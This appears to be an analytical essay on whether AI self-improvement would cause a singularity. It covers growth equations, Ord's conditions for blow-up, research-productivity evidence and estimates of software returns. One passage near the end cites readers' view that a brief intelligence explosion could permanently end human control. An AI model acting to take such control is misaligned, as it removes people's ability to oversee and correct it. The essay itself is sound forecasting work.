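Ignorance should widen the range of outcomes that people take seriously. Someone who trusts a model of technology might expect technology to double between 10 and 20 times after superintelligence and then level off. If they learn that the model can't be trusted there, they should switch to a much wider range, perhaps from 1 to 60, rather than conclude that technology will double more than 20 times. An unforeseen obstacle is just as possible as an unforeseen invention. Vinge made this point to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who had argued that something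 always resists runaway growth. Vinge replied that there might be problems nobody has guessed, but that some of the barriers people consider immutable might be misconceptions.

Vinge took the same approach when he made forecasts. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation or single grand projection. He worked through futures in which the growth of computing hardware ends in collapse, levels off and leaves people with old software forever, or lasts long enough to produce humanity's successors. He considered the last of these the most likely outcome short of disaster, but still called what would follow it "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. Porter, another of the 1998 commentators, was less patient with forecasting. He said he had determined what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping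 a coin, and that one result was that change would continue to accelerate forever.

A different reply is that people can be unsure of the details and still be sure that the changes will be profound. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* compares this to a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, where nobody can predict the moment of the explosion. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that unpredictable changes must be unimportant. But people know what the bomb will do because other bombs have exploded, while nobody has yet been able to observe whether a superintelligence runs out of ideas.

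Some things about the world after superintelligence can still be predicted. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 discussion, pointed out that a useful prediction needn't be certain, as long as it identifies some futures as more likely than others or rules some out. He expected that even a dominant AI couldn't send signals faster than light. He also noted that people can discover new limits without any new physics. In 1982, physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

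Broderick agreed that some theories are safe to rely on. He rated ideas on a ten-point "bogosity" scale for wishful thinking and nonsense. He gave quantum theory and relativity a zero ("For this year, at any rate") and science's supposed climb toward the singularity a 5.

These physical constraints, which people can still know beyond the horizon, give some support to the claim that change must end eventually. They limit what any technology can do, and no known law guarantees that one advance will always lead to another. But they don't help to show that the end will come soon.

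### Dates and short-range forecasts

Clemmensen, the enthusiast who expected everything knowable to become known, predicted that superintelligence would emerge before 1 May 2006. He also thought that nobody should believe his prediction, and Broderick quotes his remark that it is "illogical" to agree with anyone who dates the singularity a decade in advance. Clemmensen reasoned that technology advances exponentially or faster, so most of the necessary change will come in the final year. Broderick found this reasoning persuasive but called the date preposterous.

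Clemmensen's premise is true if growth is fast enough. If capability doubles every year, half of what the event requires arrives in the last year, and ten years before the event the world has only about a thousandth of it. If capability doubles every 18 months, the last year brings only 37 percent. The date is still easy to predict if the growth rate is known, and misjudging the required capability changes the prediction only slightly. With yearly doublings, someone who thinks the event requires an eighth of the capability it actually does will be three years early.

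The rate of growth matters more. If each doubling takes 18 months instead of a year, ten doublings take 15 years instead of ten. If the rate is changing, as it would be if every advance brought the next one sooner, the forecaster also has to know how quickly it is changing. Clemmensen had good reason to distrust his date because he did not know the growth rate.

AI may eventually make such forecasts better than people do. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that AI systems and professional forecasters nearly tied on short-range questions.

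Impressive skill at questions a few months ahead doesn't remove the horizon. Someone has to write each question, and nobody can write one about an invention they can't yet describe, which is Popper's problem again. Errors also build up as forecasts extend further ahead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes an argument that these errors eventually make any forecast useless, so that past some point extra intelligence brings only limited benefit.

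How far ahead someone can forecast is also better measured by the amount of technological change than by time. A forecaster who can predict three doublings of technology ahead can predict 30 years ahead when technology doubles every decade, but only three months ahead when it doubles every month. If change sped up that much, AI systems would have to get much better at forecasting just to predict as many years ahead as they do now.

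## The mathematics of growth that feeds on itself

Most mathematical models of runaway change assume that the more capable a technology is, the faster it improves. If A is the level of capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, the usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its speed of improvement, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

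When r is 2, a little algebra gives the date of the infinity. Dividing both sides by A² and integrating from time zero, when the level is A₀, gives

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and therefore A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

As t approaches 1/(kA₀), the denominator shrinks to zero and A grows without limit. With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 10. Exponential growth that began at the same rate would have reached only about 2.7 by then.

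Here are the results for several exponents when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 | Years to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999,999 | never |
| 0.5 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 0.99 | 7.2 | 14.8 | never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.01 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.94 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

Growth with an exponent of 1.01 reaches infinity in a finite time, unlike growth with an exponent of 0.99, but the two reach a millionfold gain within two years of each other. If technology could improve no more than a millionfold, it would matter little which exponent was correct.

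None of these courses levels off. Even when r is −1, so that progress slows as A rises, A grows as the square root of time and eventually passes any level. Ord notes that diminishing returns can't halt growth in models of this kind, but he attributes this to the simple form of the equation. To get a plateau, a modeler has to add something that cancels the growth at a particular level. So the power law shows how soon change would reach a limit set by something else, but not whether change must stop.

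### From Solomonoff to Kurzweil

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, contains one of the earliest models of the self-improvement loop. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff supposed that machines as capable as human computer scientists would join the research community, and that costs would fall at a rate proportional to its size. If the community doubled, costs would halve in two years instead of four. Cheaper computing would let the same budget add more machines to the community.

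Together these assumptions make the community's growth depend on the square of its size, so in the equation its size becomes infinite in a finite time. If the budget could initially buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

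Solomonoff didn't expect growth to actually reach infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. The decline had depended on a series of radically new technologies, and nobody could be sure there would be more. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years.

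Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, treated knowledge and computing speed as separate variables. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. For example, a better sorting algorithm, chip layout and type of circuit would each do this if their benefits were independent. If people do the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and speed grows exponentially. Once computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed then grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is the r = 2 case again. In the version he considered most realistic, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so growth starts out exponential and later becomes hyperbolic.

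Moravec admitted that his first assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But the singularity remained even when he weakened the assumption so that speed grew only as the square of knowledge, which could happen if knowledge both improved each computer and increased the number of computers. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. The closer the exponent is to 1, the later the singularity comes, and it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1, making speed proportional to knowledge.

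Vinge had described the feedback without equations, and in 2003 he discussed Moravec's results with Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's objection that an exponent above 1 is hard to justify theoretically. Kurzweil preferred growth proportional to A log A, and he argued for it by analogy with the internet. When the number of users doubles, the network serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. By Moravec's algebra, an equation of this kind gives double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Such growth is extremely fast, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Squaring the logarithm in the equation produces a singularity again.

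Kurzweil also found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't do much to favor his equation, because double exponential growth also passes every finite level and so would eventually be ruled out too. In Moravec's version, A starts at 1, initially grows at 100 percent a year, and exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe in a little over five years.

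Sandberg also questions a model Kurzweil published in 2001. In that model, knowledge grows with the help of computing resources, which increase exponentially regardless of how much knowledge there is. Sandberg asks why growing knowledge wouldn't also make the resources grow faster. He argues that including this feedback, which Kurzweil left out, would give the model a singularity like the others.

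### The blow-up condition

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, replaces the power law with any function f(A) that gives the speed of improvement at each level. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, the growth is singular, meaning that under its equation A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed must also stay above zero throughout, or A would stop growing.

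Suppose A takes a year to double the first time. If f(A) is A², the doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a total of two years. If f(A) is A log A, they take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total then grows without limit, although the first thousand doublings take only about seven and a half years. If f(A) is A(log A)², they take roughly 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, for a total of about 1.6 years.

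Growth can be super-exponential, eventually overtaking every exponential curve, without being singular. Pure power-law models exclude this possibility, because in them any exponent above 1 makes growth both super-exponential and singular. Ord thinks A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number because sharing results helped modestly. He later discovered that Kurzweil had made the same argument. But he considers the range between exponential and singular growth narrow in these equations. Duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it.

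### Turns of the loop

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system can't help build its successor until it exists. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI development, a step may take months or years.

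With discrete steps, each turn of the loop adds f(A) to the present level, A. If f(A) is A² and the starting level is 1, successive turns give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each turn takes a year, the level is 2 at the end of the first year, by which time the continuous equation with the same f(A) has reached infinity. The sequence still grows doubly exponentially, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time, because each turn adds a finite amount and only finitely many turns fit into that time.

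For a singularity, the turns themselves have to get shorter. Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time, and his central theorem gives two requirements for singular growth:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. The gains add up to infinity. This is the boundlessness condition.

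The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, so their gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, even infinitely many turns leave A below some limit. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many turns happen by a finite date, and together they raise A past every level.

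A loop that fails one condition produces no singularity, however easily it meets the other. Suppose the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and every turn multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the times have no finite total. If the times shrink slightly faster, so that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01, their total is finite, and gains of only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough to produce a singularity.

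Generation time is different from doubling time. In the sequence above, the turn from 1,806 to 3,263,442 contains nearly 11 doublings. If a turn takes a year, the doubling time has already fallen to about five weeks, and it will keep falling toward zero. But each turn still takes a year, so there will never be a singularity, though someone who tracked only doubling times could easily conclude otherwise.

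Ord gets the same result when progress is smooth rather than stepwise, using equations in which the speed of improvement depends on the level reached a fixed time earlier. Because he expects every turn of the feedback loop to take some minimum time, he considers super-exponential growth without a singularity the default when the feedback is strong.

### What a floor does

Ord gives a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. AI researchers run on computers, and their job is to make computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes 24 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that 6, and so on. The doubling times add up to 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite.

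If no doubling can take less than a month, however fast the researchers think, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and finish at 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. The table gives the month in which each stage is complete, and also includes a case with a six-month minimum and one with no feedback.

| Doublings | Speed | No floor | One-month floor | Six-month floor | No feedback |
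|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 72 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 54 | 120 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 | 60 | 144 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 | 84 | 240 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 47.99995 | 61.5 | 144 | 480 |

If there is room for a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings, growth ends shortly after month 61 with the one-month floor. Without a floor, it ends about two minutes before month 48. The one-month floor therefore removes the singularity but delays the end by little more than a year. A six-month floor stretches the process to 12 years, which is still far shorter than the 40 years it would take without feedback.

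A real ceiling would probably slow growth before stopping it. If the final stretch followed a logistic curve, speed would be halfway to the ceiling around month 61 and 99 percent of the way about seven months later.

Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential, because each turn still doubles the speed but now takes the same time as the last. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If the percentage gain per turn kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential until it met some other limit. Ord finds a fixed percentage gain per turn quite plausible, which leads to the course he expects: exponential growth at the pace of human research (phase 0), super-exponential growth while the generation time falls (phase 1), much faster exponential growth once it reaches its floor (phase 2), and a plateau (phase 3).

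A model with a singularity could fit much of phase 1 well, but it would become less accurate toward the end, as the generation time approached its floor and the growth rate rose more slowly. By phase 2 it would be wrong, even though the ceiling might still be far away.

The world economy may have followed a similar course before. Sandberg describes Hanson's study of world output over the last two million years, which found three successive periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. This pattern fitted the data better than a single hyperbola. There are only three periods, and estimates of Stone Age output are necessarily rough, but the pattern suggests that growth can accelerate enormously and then settle at a steady rate without nearing a ceiling.

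### Where the model fails

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a hyperbola closely fit the growth of the human population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

Sandberg notes that population stopped fitting the hyperbola after 1970, long before then. A hyperbola that passed through the three billion people alive in 1960 and ended on the predicted date would have reached about 20 billion in November 2016, when the real figure was about 7.5 billion. The economist Michael Kremer later explained the earlier growth by arguing that more people produce more inventions, which allow still more people to live, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. That feedback weakened when richer families began having fewer children, which the equation could not have predicted.

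Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argue that people should read the date when any hyperbolic trend reaches infinity as a deadline by which some other process must have taken over. They criticize Kurzweil for rejecting hyperbolic growth merely because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine. They also examined six long-run trends in the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. All six grew faster than exponentially, and a hyperbola fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential more often than not.

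Some economists have made the same mistake more formally. Sandberg describes growth theorists who required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. Among power laws, only r = 1 meets both conditions, so they concluded that growth must be exponential. Sandberg sees no good reason to require such a simplified model to hold for all time. A similar requirement would rule out Einstein's theory of gravity, which also produces infinities but works extremely well away from them.

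A growth model that goes to infinity doesn't show what will happen at that point. Population growth slowed, but the equation would have gone to infinity just the same if some new process had sped growth up.

### Measuring growth before it blows up

Ord's conditions imply that even careful measurement can't show whether an intelligence explosion is heading for a singularity, at least without strong assumptions. The conditions concern the whole course of growth, up to infinity, while people can measure only the part that has already happened. Suppose a capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, growth is super-exponential, but the capability never reaches infinity in a finite time. An economist using the power law might still conclude from the first three months that it would.

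The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario AI 2027, based one of its forecasts on the "time horizon" devised by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. In one version of the forecast, the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve reaches infinity after 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1) whatever the starting horizon, even if it is one nanosecond.

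titotal then fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's data. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data, though they still thought an imperfect model was better than intuition alone. They had also planned to switch to another method once the horizon passed a certain threshold, so they weren't relying on the curve all the way to infinity.

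More data would help, but measurements tend to run out where the curves begin to separate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 197 days over the whole period it covered. But its tests contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, which limited its ability to measure better models.

Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Such reporting seems more useful than fitting a better curve, because a company can observe how long each stage of its work takes and often tell which stages would be hard to shorten.

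### When only the measure becomes infinite

Ord's test for a singularity gives the same result for a measure and its logarithm, since neither can reach infinity without the other. But it can give different results for a machine's reliability and its mean time between failures. If failures come at random and the mean time between them is 100 hours, the machine completes about 99 percent of one-hour tasks without a failure. At 10,000 hours it completes 99.99 percent, and at infinity 100 percent. An infinite mean time between failures therefore describes a machine that never fails at these tasks, which is impressive but not physically absurd.

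Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole. The first mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained an infinity there, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates. Similarly, a measure of capability could go to infinity even though nothing the machine did was infinite.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like mean time between failures. The AI 2027 forecasters argued that a system much more generally capable than people would have an infinite horizon, because it would do better than they do at tasks of every length. titotal objected that a literally infinite horizon means success at tasks that would take a person forever. The forecasters' interpretation makes more sense, but it also makes an infinite horizon less dramatic, since we could not infer from a system's beating people at everything how much further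 machines could improve. An infinite horizon on METR's tests would show even less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clearer goals than most jobs.

A singularity in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) could also leave a machine weak in some fields. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Unlimited computing might not be enough in fields where nobody can write such a check.

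### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord believes singular growth is harder to achieve than many recent models suggest. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he still considered an explosion credible, and he thought the possible speed-ups alone made self-improvement one of the biggest issues in AI.

In the example with the one-month floor, speed doubles 12 times a year once growth becomes exponential, so computers get about 4,000 times faster every year. Even a much weaker effect would be hard to manage. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

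## Whether discoveries get harder faster than minds get better

Whether growth runs away depends on the exponent in the growth equation, which two opposing effects determine. Better AI does more research, which brings the next advance sooner. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so the next advance also takes more work. Many critics of the intelligence explosion expect the second effect to be stronger. If it is, change will slow down, though it need not stop.

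### Shrinking gains

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argued that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then become very hard to improve. As in Chalmers's counterexample, a machine could therefore improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. If the first gain is half its starting intelligence and each later gain is half the one before, its intelligence never more than doubles.

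Starting from 1, the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which take the machine to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching a limit of 2. The limit depends on the first gain, because the gains always add up to twice that. If the first gain were ten times the starting level, the machine would approach 21 times its starting level. The ceiling is built into the rule, since halving the gain each time is the same as covering half the remaining distance to a fixed point. So the example shows that a machine could improve forever without passing a ceiling, but it gives no reason to think there is one in reality.

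Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that shrinking gains can also add up without bound. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number, but extremely slowly. A machine that started at 1 and then gained 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would need more than 12,000 gains to reach 10 and more than 270 million to reach 20. At one gain a day, reaching 10 would take about 34 years and reaching 20 about 750,000 years, so the machine's progress would look like a plateau to anyone watching.

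The result depends heavily on what the fractions are measured against. If the machine improves by 100 percent of its current level, then 50 percent, then 33 percent, its level goes 1, 2, 3, 4, and it is a thousand times better after 999 gains. Yampolskiy adds that an improving machine might also find more valuable improvements, and considers it just as possible that returns won't diminish at all. Neither series is evidence about AI. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires measuring how quickly research gets harder and how much more research a better machine can do.

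### The research equation

Economists usually describe this contest with an equation that goes back to the growth theorist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labor, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of technology cuts its percentage growth by 29 percent if β is 0.5, and by half if β is 1.

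While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the number of researchers. If AI does all of it, L depends on A. Let C be a fixed stock of computers, and let A be the amount of research labor that the software gets out of each one. Then L = CA, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the power law for self-reinforcing growth, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, is exponential if they are equal, and is slower than exponential if λ is less than β.

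Suppose λ is 0.75. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.25 and growth runs away. If β is 1, the exponent is 0.75 and A eventually grows like the fourth power of time. In the table, A starts at 1 and δC^λ is 1, so technology initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year in both cases.

| Year | Level if β = 0.5 | Level if β = 1 | Speed if β = 1, per year | Growth rate if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
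| 2 | 16 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 67% |
| 3 | 256 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 57% |
| 4 | no value | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 36 | | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 396 | | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

When β is 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better, so the growth rate falls toward zero. But the machines still make more progress each year than the year before, and technology eventually passes any given level. As with any power law, change can end altogether only because of something the equation leaves out, such as a finite stock of discoveries.

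### How much harder ideas have become

The best-known historical evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They measured research effort as a rough number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research was meant to improve, divided by that number.

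Computer chips are the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. For the United States economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. On those figures, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

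This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that β is above λ. In those 43 years the transistor count doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, which in the research equation means that λ is about five times β. If chips had done their own research, and nothing else had limited progress, the industry would have been far above the threshold for runaway growth, despite its well-known diminishing returns. The economy as a whole was far below the threshold, since each doubling of productivity took about three doublings of effort.

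The answer depends on which of these cases AI research resembles. Chips are the more natural comparison, but transistor counts don't measure how much research a computer can do, and chip designers also depended on costly factories and on advances made elsewhere.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that they would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

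Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, and in the 2000s fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder no matter who looks for them. He allows one exception, which is that human researchers need ever longer to learn what others have already discovered, and machines are much better at that. But he thinks that even a slow decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

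A reader commenting on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, replies that research output can grow faster than difficulty does. This is correct, because the benefits compound along with the difficulty. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A makes further percentage growth 41 percent harder but speeds up research by 68 percent, so the growth rate rises by about 19 percent with every doubling. With β at 1, it falls by about 16 percent. Thorstad's examples establish that ideas get harder to find, but he needs to show that difficulty rises faster than research speeds up.

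The same problem affects part of Thorstad's reply to Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that the rate at which intelligence improves equals the design effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. He supposed that roughly constant human effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling, and he derived hyperbolic growth from this. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, since it had grown 18-fold for chips. He is right about the history, but growth still runs away after correcting for it. In the research equation, Bostrom's assumptions amount to a λ of 1 and a β of 0, which give an exponent of 2. Correcting β to fit the chip figures lowers the exponent to about 1.8.

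Thorstad also objects to Bostrom that machine intelligence hasn't grown in step with hardware. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Ord's point about chess ratings weakens this argument, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth in the underlying quantity. The argument in the comment on the digest doesn't require measuring intelligence. If AI keeps making a researcher's year of work cheaper, the total amount of research could explode without any one machine being a million times cleverer than a person. That would be enough to transform technology if a great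 many ordinary researchers can do what a few brilliant ones do.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers seems sound. Thorstad replies that the contrast between Turing and an average person is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained, so it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

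He also argues that a single bottleneck could slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run much faster and the rest can't, the algorithm speeds up at most tenfold. This is a serious point, but the limit rises to a hundredfold if the slow part shrinks to a hundredth. A further argument is that energy, capital and the laws of physics will hold machines back, but those limits would apply however easy the discoveries were.

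Thorstad thinks that claims about such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence. The comment replies that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over its history, so continuing to do so would not be extraordinary. That pattern is disputed, and population growth has already shown that such a pattern can end. Thorstad's standard is fair for predictions of accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude, but the claim that growth must end soon after superintelligence appears needs evidence too.

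Readers of the digest also asked why growth has to be sustained. One thought that a few days would be enough, because people would no longer be the most intelligent agents or in control of their future. The reply was that a brief acceleration would be more like the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. Both can be right, because a short explosion could permanently end human control and still leave technology on a plateau a month later.

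Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the fullest case on the other side in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that each doubling of research input had brought between one and four doublings in the efficiency of AI software. They accept that this can't continue forever, because a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. But they see no good reason for the limit to lie just above the first AI systems able to automate AI research. Humans were merely the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and they still gain from larger populations and more specialization. Those first AI systems would also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

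### The newest estimates

The arguments so far treat many weak researchers as a substitute for a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work a given amount of computing does on those tasks. In the model, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). A software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating with a fixed number of computers and human researchers, requires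 both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The number σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. The left-hand condition compares λ with β, as before, but η allows efficiency to grow faster or slower than A. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks with no added labor. When the weaker of the two is below 1, progress slows relative to the level already reached, as in the case above where β was 1.

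Tadepalli estimated efficiency gains from the rate at which the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science had fallen, combined with three estimates from the training of AI models. By this estimate, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at the leading AI companies had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times for every doubling of research input, barely above the threshold of 1.

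The estimate for capability looks more favorable, at 3.45. It relies on METR's time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. An explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80 percent of the draws. No explosion occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, while one occurred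 in 85 percent of the draws when it was in the fastest fifth.

Other researchers have estimated the same kind of return, the number of doublings in software efficiency for each doubling of research input. Tadepalli collects their results:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
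| Efficiency of AI systems, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. When the return is close to 1, it also takes a long time to tell which side it is on. Once Tadepalli's model settles into its long-run pattern, ten doublings of cumulative research raise the growth rate by about 60 percent if the return is 1.07, lower it by about 7 percent if the return is 0.99, and lower it by more than two-thirds if the return is 0.83.

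The numbers may be even less reliable than this suggests. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and on models with the wrong form. It finds some evidence of increasing returns to AI software research but considers that evidence highly uncertain, and it recommends targeted experiments. This caution seems right, at least for efficiency, since Tadepalli reports that existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

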